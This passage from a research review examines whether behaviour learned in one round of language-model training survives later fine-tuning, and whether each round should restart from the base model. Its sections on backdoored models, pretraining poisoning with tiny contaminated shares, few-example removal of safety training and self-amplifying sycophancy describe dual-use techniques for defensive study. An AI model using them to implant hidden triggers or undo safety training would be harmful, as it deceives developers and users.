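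All three models gave safe answers about equally often, but the two that had once been trained on those answers still predicted them better. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards the pretrained distribution doesn't explain why this difference grows with the length of the original training.

The formula may explain why the trace would speed relearning. The alignment score adds up the probabilities of all aligned replies, so it can return to its old value while the probabilities of individual aligned replies remain different. If the model still gives more probability to the particular refusals it once learned, the same data will match its aligned replies more closely the second time and produce a larger driving force.

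Some of the trace may be general familiarity with the material. Both behaviours in the sentiment experiment involved writing film reviews, so the reversal gave the model more practice with reviews. Comparison with a model first trained for equally long on neutral reviews would show how much this matters. As with facts, faster relearning shows that something remains, but not that the whole behaviour does.

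When a developer fine-tunes the same model over several rounds, a score that has returned to normal is therefore poor evidence that an unwanted behaviour has gone. The behaviour may come back quickly if a later round includes data similar to the data that caused it.

### Behaviour learned partly during pretraining

Developers can also make a behaviour more durable by introducing it earlier in training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. In the main experiments, they first pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained it on a target dataset, either text about music or a collection of instructions with answers. Finally, they trained it on 200 million tokens of other data, such as chemistry text, and measured how much of the target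 skill it had kept.

The experiments varied how much of the target dataset pretraining included, from none to one full pass. The target datasets were music text of 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, so a full pass made up only about 0.3% to 3% of pretraining. In the second stage, every model trained on the target data until its loss on unseen music text stopped improving.

After that second stage, the models performed almost equally well on music, however much of it they had seen in pretraining. But after the last stage, which trained them on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had lower loss on music text. A developer who tested the models before the last stage would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

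Models with early exposure had trained on the music data more times in total, which might have explained the result. So Feng and colleagues ran another experiment in which each model trained on the data exactly once, part of it in pretraining and the rest in the second stage. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the model worse at music right after the second stage, but better at it after the chemistry training. The amount of music data was the same, so the difference must have come from when and how the model trained on it.

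A model can also keep an old skill because it has learned less of the new one. To check for this, Feng and colleagues compared the models across many learning rates and four combinations of datasets. When models performed equally well on the new task, those with early exposure kept more of the target skill. A 1-billion-parameter model showed a similar improvement.

Their explanation is that early exposure gives a skill its own internal features. They prove this for a simple network with two layers of weights, where a feature's strength is the product of two weights, a × b. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. If both are zero, neither can change. If both are 0.001, the feature initially grows 250,000 times more slowly than if both were 0.5, for the same error. A model that reaches the second stage without a music feature therefore adapts by changing features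 it also uses for other text. Chemistry training then changes those shared features again.

A small share of early data can be enough to create a separate feature. If a feature has a strength of 20 in the music data, and that data makes up 3% of pretraining, the feature's effective strength in pretraining is 0.6, rather than the 0 it would be without the music data. The network learns the feature if 0.6 is above a certain threshold. Chemistry text doesn't activate the feature, so training on chemistry doesn't change it, just as it doesn't change a fact if the keys don't overlap.

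Two things limit what this shows about early data. First, the early music text was mixed with ordinary web text, whereas the second stage contained only music, so mixing may have made the skill last regardless of timing. Feng and colleagues cite Sam and colleagues (2026), who found that changes to pretraining data intended to improve safety had more effect when they began earlier, but an earlier start can also mean more exposure. Second, Feng and colleagues measured general skill, using loss on unseen text of the same kind. That skill lasted, but word-for-word passages placed early in pretraining faded.

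### Changing only the order

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, come closer to isolating order. They trained small transformers on an artificial language that described people's names, jobs and homes. Rules linked some of these details. For example, anyone named Bob had to be a builder. Some training sentences broke the rules, and the researchers arranged those sentences in two ways:

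- In the balanced version, 40% of sentences broke the rules throughout pretraining.
- In the imbalanced version, the share rose steadily from 5% to 80%, with the same overall amount of rule-breaking data.

They then fine-tuned every model on sentences that followed the rules. Afterwards, both groups broke almost no rules when writing freely. But when asked for Bob's job, models from the imbalanced version gave significantly less probability to answers that broke the rule, even though they had seen mostly rule-breaking sentences at the end of pretraining. If the most recent pretraining data mattered most, these models should have been harder to correct. Instead, early exposure to mostly correct data had made later alignment training more effective.

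Models from the imbalanced version also relied more on the first layer to connect the name to the job. Blocking that connection increased rule-breaking more in these models than in the balanced ones.

A second experiment suggests that separate storage matters more than which behaviour comes first. Bruijns and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last letter of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. When one task dominated early training, the model learned the two tasks with partly separate components. When both appeared equally often from the start, the models that learned them at all used a shared pathway. The researchers then trained the models to refuse one of the tasks. Models with a shared pathway often refused the other task too, while models with separate components rarely did, regardless of which task came first.

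This result may differ from that of Feng and colleagues, who found that mixing data together helped, because the studies mixed different kinds of data. Feng and colleagues added a small amount of music data to web text, and the two didn't contradict each other. The two copying tasks required conflicting answers to similar prompts, and the balanced models saw equal amounts of both. In each study, the behaviour that held up best under later training seemed to have its own features. Bruijns and colleagues caution that their models and tasks are very simple, and it isn't clear whether the order of pretraining data has the same effect on large models.

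Larger models retain information about the order in which they learned things. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts in turn, using made-up names for real people. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell whether a name came from the first set or the last. It was right about 90% of the time, even for names left out of its training.

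The record mostly reflects how recently the model saw a name. Training the model again on an earlier set moved that set to the "most recent" end of the scale, and longer training on a set moved it in the same direction. However, recency can't be the whole explanation. After 30 further passes over all six sets mixed together, the model had seen every name equally recently, but the probe still separated the first set from the last 63% of the time in one version of the experiment and about 60% in another. When the researchers mixed the sets from the beginning, the probe did no better than chance.

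Training order can leave a trace in a model, and removing that trace would not lower the loss in later training. The trace doesn't give old content an advantage. Along the main direction that Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied, the oldest set of names looked most like names the model had never seen. But the trace could help a model treat old and new claims differently. The researchers fine-tuned the model to report when it had learned a name, with about 80% accuracy.

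### Behaviour that researchers implanted on purpose

To test whether unwanted behaviour persists, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) took pretrained models and fine-tuned them on a large amount of data that taught them to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, so an unwanted behaviour does not have to be learned early to survive safety training.

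Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, implanted behaviour during pretraining instead. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was contaminated. They then gave the models two kinds of alignment training, first on good answers and then on comparisons between better and worse ones. They tested four behaviours separately, and three persisted:

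- **Writing nonsense when a cue appeared.** Some models did this for up to 100% of prompts that contained the cue, and behaved normally without it.
- **Repeating the prompt when a cue appeared.** Models with more than 1 billion parameters revealed more of their prompts this way than unaltered models did in response to a hand-written request.
- **Favouring a chosen product or a false claim.** This needed no cue, and affected questions in wordings that the models had not seen in the contaminated data.
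- **Helping with harmful requests when a cue appeared.** This did not measurably persist. After alignment training, the contaminated models were no less safe than the clean ones.

The nonsense behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the training data, or 1 million tokens, was contaminated. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of elasticity, in which the smallest dataset should lose the most influence when training continues.

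Alignment training directly opposed only the fourth behaviour. The alignment data included safe answers to harmful requests, but nothing aimed at the cues for nonsense or repetition, or at the favoured products. On this explanation, the other three behaviours survived because later training mostly did not target them.

But the models may never have learned the fourth behaviour properly. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to measure most of the behaviours before alignment training, so they can't show how strong this one was then. They suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn it, because the cue often made them produce incoherent text after alignment training. The incoherent text also means that some effect of the contamination remained, even though the models didn't give harmful help.

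A harmful behaviour that Hubinger and colleagues implanted late survived safety training, while one that Zhang and colleagues implanted during pretraining did not. The studies differ in too many ways to show that late implants last longer, but together they are evidence against a general rule that behaviour learned earlier lasts longer. Zhang and colleagues placed the contaminated documents at random positions in pretraining, so their results don't show whether the first part of pretraining has a special influence.

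### If early behaviour lasts, why is safety training so easy to undo?

Later fine-tuning can weaken safety training, which might seem to show that later training overrides what a model learned earlier. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, cite earlier work in which training on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety. They also found that harmless data can weaken it. When they fine-tuned an aligned version of Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary instructions, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 3.2% to 9.8%.

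The amount of damage depended on which examples were used for training. Bach and colleagues calculated how large a gradient each instruction produced in the aligned model, then trained separate copies of the model on different groups of instructions.

| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful requests that succeeded, Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful requests that succeeded, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
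| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The copies trained on the examples with the largest gradients made predictions closest to the pretrained model's, which fits the elasticity account. But those examples mostly required very short answers, whereas the aligned model had learned to give long ones. Larger errors produce larger changes, so these examples would probably damage a recently learned style of answering even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretrained state. In some parts of the final layer, the gradients of these examples pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights, but the correlations were modest and the middle layers showed no such effect.

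Safety training is easy to undo, which is evidence that earlier behaviour survives it. Ten examples can't teach a model how to answer every kind of dangerous question. If they make it do so, it must already have had the knowledge and ability to answer, and safety training had only made it less likely to use them.

The same reasoning applies in the other direction. Zheng and colleagues restored nearly all of a model's lost refusals with ten examples, and Huang and colleagues quickly reversed the effects of training on bad advice. In both cases, the model could easily switch back to a behaviour it had stopped showing. A short, late stage of training can therefore determine which behaviour a model normally shows, while the alternatives remain available for a long time. Elasticity is the stronger claim that switching back to pretrained behaviour is easier than moving away from it, but there is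 less evidence for this.

### Early, abundant or broadly supported?

Pretraining comes first, uses the most data and covers the widest range of situations, so observing that pretrained behaviour lasts isn't enough to show which of these makes it last. Experiments that vary one factor at a time are more useful.

| Experiment | What differed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruijns and colleagues, artificial language | Order of rule-breaking data | Total amount | Mostly correct early data made later alignment more effective |
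| Feng and colleagues, one pass in total | Share of target data in pretraining | Total amount | Early, mixed exposure improved retention |
| Wei and colleagues, timing runs | When planted text appeared | Number of copies | Early text faded |
| Ji and colleagues, TinyLlama | Amount of pretraining | Model design | More pretraining, faster rebound |
| Huang and colleagues, refusals | Variety of refusals | Harmful requests | Varied refusals lasted longer |
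| Zhang and colleagues | Type of implanted behaviour | Contaminated share | The one that alignment training opposed did not persist |

Whether a behaviour lasts depends on more than how early the model learned it. Order did matter when the amount of data was fixed, but text planted early in training later faded, and a conditional behaviour that researchers implanted after pretraining survived. Early data seems to have a lasting effect when it leads the model to build separate features that later training doesn't change.

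The amount of training data can't explain why 1 million contaminated tokens had a lasting effect, or why models trained on the same amount of data in a different order behaved differently. The TinyLlama comparison does give some support to the idea that the behaviour trained on more data prevails, and repetition strengthens memories of text.

The idea that broadly supported behaviour persists fits more of the evidence. Varied refusals outlasted a single stock sentence, and O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples helped a model keep facts it had learned earlier. If a model has learned a behaviour in many wordings and situations, a small fine-tuning dataset will contradict only some of them. However, a behaviour that depends on one rare cue can also persist, even though it is very narrow.

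In these cases, later training leaves most of what supports the behaviour unchanged. A broad behaviour is supported in many places, so later training is likely to miss some of them. A behaviour triggered by a rare cue survives because the cue never appears in later training. A refusal in one fixed form has neither protection if the new data covers similar requests or pushes the model towards a different style of answer. If this explanation is right, the amount of early data would still matter, partly because a larger dataset usually covers more situations.

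No experiment has directly tested, in a large model, whether learning a behaviour early in itself helps it survive later training. Researchers would need to teach one behaviour with a fixed number of examples, and separately vary when the examples appear, how many kinds of situation they cover, and whether later training includes those situations. If timing still made a large difference to how well the behaviour survived when the other two factors were equal, that would be evidence that early learning itself helps.

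## Should each round start from the base model or from the last checkpoint?

Restarting from the base model is usually safer if the developer still has the earlier data and enough compute to train on it again. It keeps one round's mistakes out of the next round's starting weights. In the few direct comparisons, it also gave higher accuracy, and in preference training it stopped unwanted traits from building up. Continuing from the last checkpoint takes less compute and keeps skills that the developer can't easily recreate from data. Neither approach removes what the base model has already learned, and a restarted model can still learn an old fault from training data that an earlier model wrote.

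### What each regime carries forward

A round of restarting has three steps:

1. Gather the training data, often with help from the previous round's model.
2. Load the base model.
3. Train it on the data and save the result.

Continuing changes only step 2, where the developer loads the previous round's model instead. If M₀ is the base model, Mⱼ the model after round j and Dⱼ the data for that round, then

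restarting: Mⱼ = train(M₀, Dⱼ)

continuing: Mⱼ = train(Mⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ)

Restarting from the base model carries only data from one round to the next, while continuing from the last checkpoint also carries the weights. The developer decides separately whether the dataset Dⱼ contains just the newest examples or everything collected so far. Restarting normally requires everything. When continuing, the developer can leave out the old examples and rely on the weights to retain them, but the model may forget them.

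Even when each round restarts from the base model, earlier rounds still affect later ones. The previous round's model may write new training examples or grade them, and its mistakes may show which examples to add.

### A wrong example over four rounds

Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions. Each round makes three passes over all the data collected so far, except anything the shop has deleted. One example in the first round says that a kettle has a five-year guarantee, when the correct answer is two years. The table shows how many times the current weights have been trained on that example.

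| Round | Restarting, deleted after round 1 | Continuing, deleted after round 1 | Restarting, never deleted | Continuing, never deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

If the shop deletes the example and restarts from the base model, the new model will never have been trained on it. If the shop continues from the last checkpoint, deleting the example only prevents further training on it. Even if the shop has added a corrected example, by round four the wrong answer may be erased, hidden or competing with the right one, and the shop would have to test the model to find out which.

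If nobody notices the mistake, it persists either way. A model restarted from the base learns it again from three passes in each round, while a model continued from the last checkpoint has had twelve passes by the end of round four. The later passes change the weights less, but they reverse any forgetting since the previous round.

An error can survive a restart from the base model if an earlier model generated some of the new training data. Suppose the round-one model also writes 200 practice answers for round two, and six of them mention the five-year guarantee. Deleting the original example leaves those six in place, so even a restarted model will learn the wrong answer, now from six different wordings instead of one.

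### Does restarting give better accuracy?

*LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024) compared the two starting points in a method that expands a small training set by targeting the model's mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 examples and tested it on the same 100. GPT-3.5 then wrote a new, similar example for each one the model got wrong, and the researchers added these to the training set. They repeated the process for ten rounds. They ran the comparison on GSM8K (school maths problems) and CaseHOLD (questions about legal cases).

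| Task | Regime | Generated examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Continuing | 230 | 14.71% |
| GSM8K | Restarting | 471 | 23.75% |
| CaseHOLD | Continuing | 154 | 60.50% |
| CaseHOLD | Restarting | 198 | 64.50% |

Restarting from the base model was 9 percentage points better on maths and 4 points better on law than continuing from the last checkpoint. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the continued models overfitted because they trained on the same 100 original examples round after round.

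The continued models also ended up with less training data. A model that has trained on the original examples for several rounds gets fewer of them wrong, so GPT-3.5 writes fewer new ones. On GSM8K, continuing produced an average of 23 new examples per round, while restarting produced 47. The missing data could account for much of the gap, even if the continued weights were as good a starting point.

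But accuracy depends on more than the number of examples. When GPT-3.5 wrote 490 maths examples in a single step instead of across ten rounds, accuracy was only 16.30%. A better test would be to train the base model on the 230 examples that the continuing run collected. If it also scored about 15%, the data rather than the starting weights would explain the low accuracy.

Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller penalty in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*. They trained Gemma 2B to write emails, reviews and other texts in a particular user's style. In each of three rounds, the latest model wrote 32 outputs for every prompt, a larger model scored them, and the best ones became training data. They normally restarted from the base model each round. When they started from an already fine-tuned checkpoint instead, the model reached 96% of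 the performance it achieved with restarts. By the same measure, the continued models in the other experiment reached 94% on CaseHOLD but only 62% on GSM8K, so the maths result may be an unusually bad case for continuing.

### Do unwanted traits grow from round to round?

A developer who trains each model on the previous model's output might worry that a slight bias will grow stronger every time. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) with seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck. For each trait, they fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed it, then used that model's output to train the next model, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the replies showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in round four or later was at least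 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

**Restarting with ordinary fine-tuning** rarely amplified anything. When the models trained on free-standing documents, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs. It was also rare when they trained on replies to users, and it depended on small details. The belief in luck grew in some runs that began with 24 examples of it, but with 26 examples it nearly disappeared by round six.

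Roe and colleagues also tried to reproduce cases of amplification using new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 attempts when they kept the same first model, and in 1 of 170 when they retrained that model too. These runs usually lost coherence as the trait grew. One model scored almost the maximum for luck with replies that were mostly emojis.

Continuing with preference training reliably amplified some traits. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the "chosen" reply over the "rejected" one. To imitate users who always prefer the newer version, they took the chosen replies from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. The belief in luck and a mystical, effusive tone grew under a wide range of settings, and in some runs became extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give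 harmful advice hardly grew.

When Roe and colleagues restarted every round of preference training from the initial model, nearly all the amplification disappeared. The exception was a run that combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round, and even there the score stopped rising after the second round.

The DPO loss suggests why the starting point matters so much:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of chosen reply − gain of rejected reply))

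Each gain is the rise in a reply's log-probability compared with a reference model. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the developer chooses. In both versions of the experiment, the reference was the model the round started from. The gains are therefore zero at the start of every round, so each round pushes the model afresh, however far earlier rounds have moved it.

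When a round continues from the last checkpoint, the chosen replies come from the same model that is about to be trained. Training a model to imitate its own typical output gives it almost no consistent direction, because the pushes from different samples roughly cancel out. Most of the push at first therefore comes from the rejected replies, and it moves the model further from the initial model. When a round restarts from the initial model, the rejected replies are the ones that resemble the model's own output, so the push is mainly towards imitating the previous round's model. Imitation has a target to approach, whereas moving away from the initial model has no natural stopping point.

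For the same reason, continuing from the last checkpoint is not enough on its own to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they repeatedly fine-tuned one model on its own documents without resetting it. Amplification required both continuing and the same preference in every round. Real users might supply such a preference, for instance by consistently favouring replies that agree with them.

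Preference training also did less damage to coherence. Coherence scores mostly stayed high while the trait grew, though sentences were much shorter by round four. A developer is more likely to miss this kind of change than one that makes the model answer in emojis. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. They used a 4-billion-parameter model, 12 test questions per trait and mostly 40 to 160 pairs per round, so larger systems may behave differently.

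### What developers have chosen

Salemi and colleagues built on ReST-EM, an earlier self-training method by Singh and colleagues (2024), and restarted from the base model in every round. Each round still benefited from the previous one, because the improved model generated the next model's training data.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) instead starts each round from the last checkpoint. A language model writes its own problems, checks them and trains on them over several rounds. The method uses two copies of the model, a student that trains directly and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's, and carries both sets of weights into the next round. The stated reason is that a better teacher writes better problems, checks them more reliably and gives the student more accurate targets.

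Better problems and better checking don't require continuing from the last checkpoint, since the latest model could prepare the data and the base model could train on it. But two features of the method should limit the damage from carrying weights forward. The averaging means a change has little effect on the teacher unless it persists over many batches. The developers also remove problems that duplicate those from earlier rounds, which reduces repeated exposure.

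Developers can also return to an intermediate checkpoint. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) describes an automated system for fine-tuning models in successive trials. In one run, it trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model to follow instructions more precisely. The fourth trial failed, so the fifth started from the third checkpoint and used a revised version of the fourth trial's data. This discarded the failed trial's changes to the weights and kept the earlier progress.

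Later in the run, the eighth trial started from the seventh checkpoint, as usual. It added about 8,500 new examples to the seventh trial's collection of 20,575, then filtered the combined set. Each trial made three passes over its data, so the model trained six times on any example that survived filtering in both trials.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint works well if the developer notices a failure straight away. But if a fault enters in the first round and nobody finds it until the fourth, every checkpoint since the first contains it, and the base model is the only clean starting point left.

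### Why continuing can make a model worse

The best-known evidence that a previous model can be a poor starting point comes from image classifiers. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained classifiers on half of a dataset until they stopped improving, then trained them on all of it. They compared these "warm-started" models with models trained on the full dataset from random weights. An 18-layer network trained with Adam had the following accuracy on unseen images:

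| Dataset | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Both kinds of model fitted the training images equally well, so training accuracy would not have revealed the problem. A few passes over the first half were enough to cause it. When Ash and Adams added images 1,000 at a time and trained the model fully after each addition, the gap widened as the data grew.

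Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took about as long as it did from random weights. The final weights of these models also correlated little with their starting weights, which suggests that they did well only by forgetting most of what they had learned in the first phase.

Ash and Adams found that new images produced much larger gradients than old ones in warm-started models. To restore the balance, they proposed a method called "shrink and perturb", which changes every weight before the next round:

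new starting weight = λ × old weight + a small random number

Here λ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.6, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.30 plus some noise. In many networks, shrinking the weights makes the model less confident without changing which answer ranks first. Shrinking the weights and adding noise closed the accuracy gap, and the models still learned faster than when they started from random weights.

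These results apply only loosely to language models. A developer who restarts a language model goes back to a pretrained base, which is itself a warm start, rather than to random weights. Ash and Adams say that their findings don't contradict the benefits of pretraining. Training on the first half of the data in their experiments is more like an early round of fine-tuning. A model that has fully fitted a small dataset in such a round may generalise less well after later training on a larger one.

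Neural networks can also become slower to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity, which is different from forgetting what they learned before. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed that networks trained by standard methods on a long series of tasks gradually got worse at learning, until they did no better than a shallow network. Their experiments covered image recognition and reinforcement learning.

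Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

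At first, experience with other languages helped most of the larger models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got slower at it. The two smallest models began to decline after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The researchers fitted this formula to the point where the decline began:

number of 5-billion-token tasks = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.8269

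Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. At 3 million tokens per fine-tuning round, as in the earlier example, reaching that total would take 600,000 rounds.

A few small rounds are therefore unlikely to wear out a model in this way. The comparison isn't exact, because it applies the formula well beyond the sizes the researchers tested, and fine-tuning on narrow, repeated data may do more harm per token. But much of the risk probably lies in the base model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw the same decline when they mixed all eight languages throughout training, as in ordinary pretraining.

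*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. The paper compares fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a released model, from different stages of pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored 2% to 3% lower on several tests than the 2.3-trillion-token version. The paper did not find this drop in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

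Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small models, the models with more pretraining lost more of their performance. In a simplified network, they calculated what happens when pretraining adds one more feature and noise then disturbs the weights:

change in loss after noise ≥ (2dγ² − s) × s

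Here s is the strength of the feature, d is the width of the network, and γ is the size of the noise. If d is 100 and γ is 0.1, then 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 1 then lowers the loss before noise is added but raises the loss after noise by at least 1. Only features stronger than 2 can be worth learning in this case. Late pretraining adds the weakest features, so at some point each new feature adds more loss under noise than it removes.

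Both approaches begin with the same base model, so overtraining doesn't directly favour either. However, it makes large changes to the weights more damaging, and those changes can add up over many rounds if each starts from the last checkpoint. Lowering the learning rate reduces the damage but can also limit what the model learns. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so they did not measure how such damage builds up over several rounds.

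**Effects of earlier training.** Two models can finish training with the same settings and still differ because of earlier stages, an effect called hysteresis. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tested for it in preference training of Mistral 7B. Some models trained for 200 steps with β set to 0.01. Others first trained for 200 steps at 0.02, then for 200 at 0.01. Pollanen used five random seeds and scored how strongly each model preferred correct answers to incorrect ones, with positive scores indicating a preference for correct answers.

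| Test | β of 0.01 only | β of 0.02, then 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Following a required format | −0.76 | −1.02 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 |

The differences in logic and format were statistically significant, but the difference in resisting false claims was not. Each test had only two to four questions.

The models with the extra stage also trained for twice as many steps, which may have caused the losses regardless of the order of settings. Training another group for 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the two explanations. Pollanen treats the higher setting, a larger β, as stronger pressure to satisfy the preferences, whereas Roe and colleagues describe β as a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Either way, the later stage did not undo the effects of the earlier one, so a developer who continues from the last checkpoint can't assume that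 returning to a good setting will restore the model.

### The case for continuing

Continuing from the last checkpoint can save a lot of computation. Suppose a developer collects an equal batch of data in each round, and training on one batch takes one unit of computation. Training on only the new batch each time takes n units over n rounds. Restarting from the base model with all the data so far takes 1 + 2 + … + n units, or n(n + 1)/2. Over ten rounds, that is 10 units compared with 55. The saving comes from leaving out the old data, but that is when forgetting is most likely. Continuing on all the data still takes 55 units, unless the model needs fewer passes because it has already learned most of that data. Replaying a small share of the old data takes much less.

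Sometimes the old data is unavailable, for example because a customer asked for it to be deleted. A skill may also have come from reinforcement learning, where the model improved by trying many answers and no fixed dataset contains what it learned. The developer can ask the latest model to write examples and train the base model on those, but copying a model through its output loses some detail. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, unwanted traits often faded when restarted models were trained on small samples of their predecessors' output, and a useful skill could fade in the same way.

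Restarting also raises a practical problem when a new base model comes out, because the developer would have to repeat all the earlier fine-tuning. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, found that a developer can often reuse the weight changes from the old version. They subtract the old base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, then add the difference to the new base:

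new model = new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

They tested this by adding the changes from Llama 3.0's instruction tuning to the Llama 3.1 base model, without any further training.

| Model (8 billion parameters) | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6% | 36.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 base plus changes from 3.0 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 65.1% |
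| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5% | 80.5% | 72.9% |

The combined model got most of the maths improvement that instruction tuning provides and followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own version, but it lost a little general knowledge. The method also raised Llama 3.1 Instruct's score on a Turkish test from 27.7% to 43.2%, using the changes from fine-tuning Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish.

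Transferring fine-tuning changes from one base model to another can fail badly if the two models are too different. Lin and colleagues treated five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B as successive versions and fine-tuned each on the same maths data. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the fourth checkpoint raised this to 77.1%, but adding those from the first lowered it to 19.6%. Further fine-tuning brought the second combination up to 78.6%.

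The researchers also tried adding the changes from each version to the next, training that version on the maths data, and carrying the updated changes forward again. The third version scored 67.0% this way, compared with 60.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. For the last version, the advantage was only about 2 points. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the carried changes already reflected earlier training on the same data.

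If the base model hasn't changed, adding the difference back to it recreates the last checkpoint, so the method is a form of continuing that also works across versions. It has the same drawback, because the difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, which can include memorised records and learned mistakes as well as skills. Lin and colleagues tested only skills, so we can't tell from their results whether memorised text was carried over too.

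### What restarting cannot remove

Restarting undoes only the training that happened after the chosen starting point. Facts from the pretraining data stay in the weights, and so does behaviour that someone implanted during pretraining, such as the nonsense output in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Developers often restart from a released model that has already had instruction tuning, so they also keep the effects of that stage.

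Generated training data can carry a trait past a restart. Roe and colleagues reset the weights in every round, so only the generated text connected one model to the next. They found that, with enough examples, the mystical tone still persisted for at least 20 rounds.

In that experiment, a reader could easily have recognised the trait in the text, but it may not always be so obvious. Roe and colleagues cite *Subliminal Learning* by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that one model can pass a belief to another through training data that never explicitly mentions it. Searching the data for signs of an unwanted trait may therefore miss some of the examples that transmit it.

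A developer who restarts from the base model to remove a fault should also discard any data written by models that had the fault, or have a clean model rewrite it. This requires a record of which checkpoint produced each example. It is also worth testing the base model for the fault before retraining, because restarting will not help if the base model already has it.

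## How can developers limit what one round leaves for the next?

Developers can limit what a round of fine-tuning leaves behind by making fewer passes over the data, stopping earlier and choosing carefully what to replay. Removing memorised content afterwards is harder because most methods stop the model from producing it without erasing it, and further training often brings it back. Training a fresh model on the treated model's outputs works better but takes far more compute.

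### Fewer passes over the data

Making fewer passes over the training data needs no extra compute and reduces repetition, one of the main causes of memorisation. The effect on performance depends on the task. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites studies in which the benefit of repeating data shrank after about four passes, but it also cites the developers of Phi-4, who reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data.

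Repetition may be worth the risk of memorisation when the training examples are long worked solutions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* held the number of updates fixed and found that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did better on hard maths and science questions when trained on fewer examples for more passes. For instance, eight passes over 1,000 examples take as many updates as one pass over 8,000. The repeated passes give the model more chances to memorise each of the 1,000 examples, but they leave the other 7,000 out of training. A developer could therefore repeat a small set that contains nothing sensitive.

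If each round starts from the previous round's model and reuses the old examples, the passes over those examples add up. Cutting passes from three per round to one reduces the number of times the model has trained on the oldest examples by the end of round four from 12 to four.

### When to stop

The stopping rule can greatly change the number of training passes. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), stopping based on validation loss would have ended training after about two passes, but the graded quality of the models' answers held steady or rose through eight.

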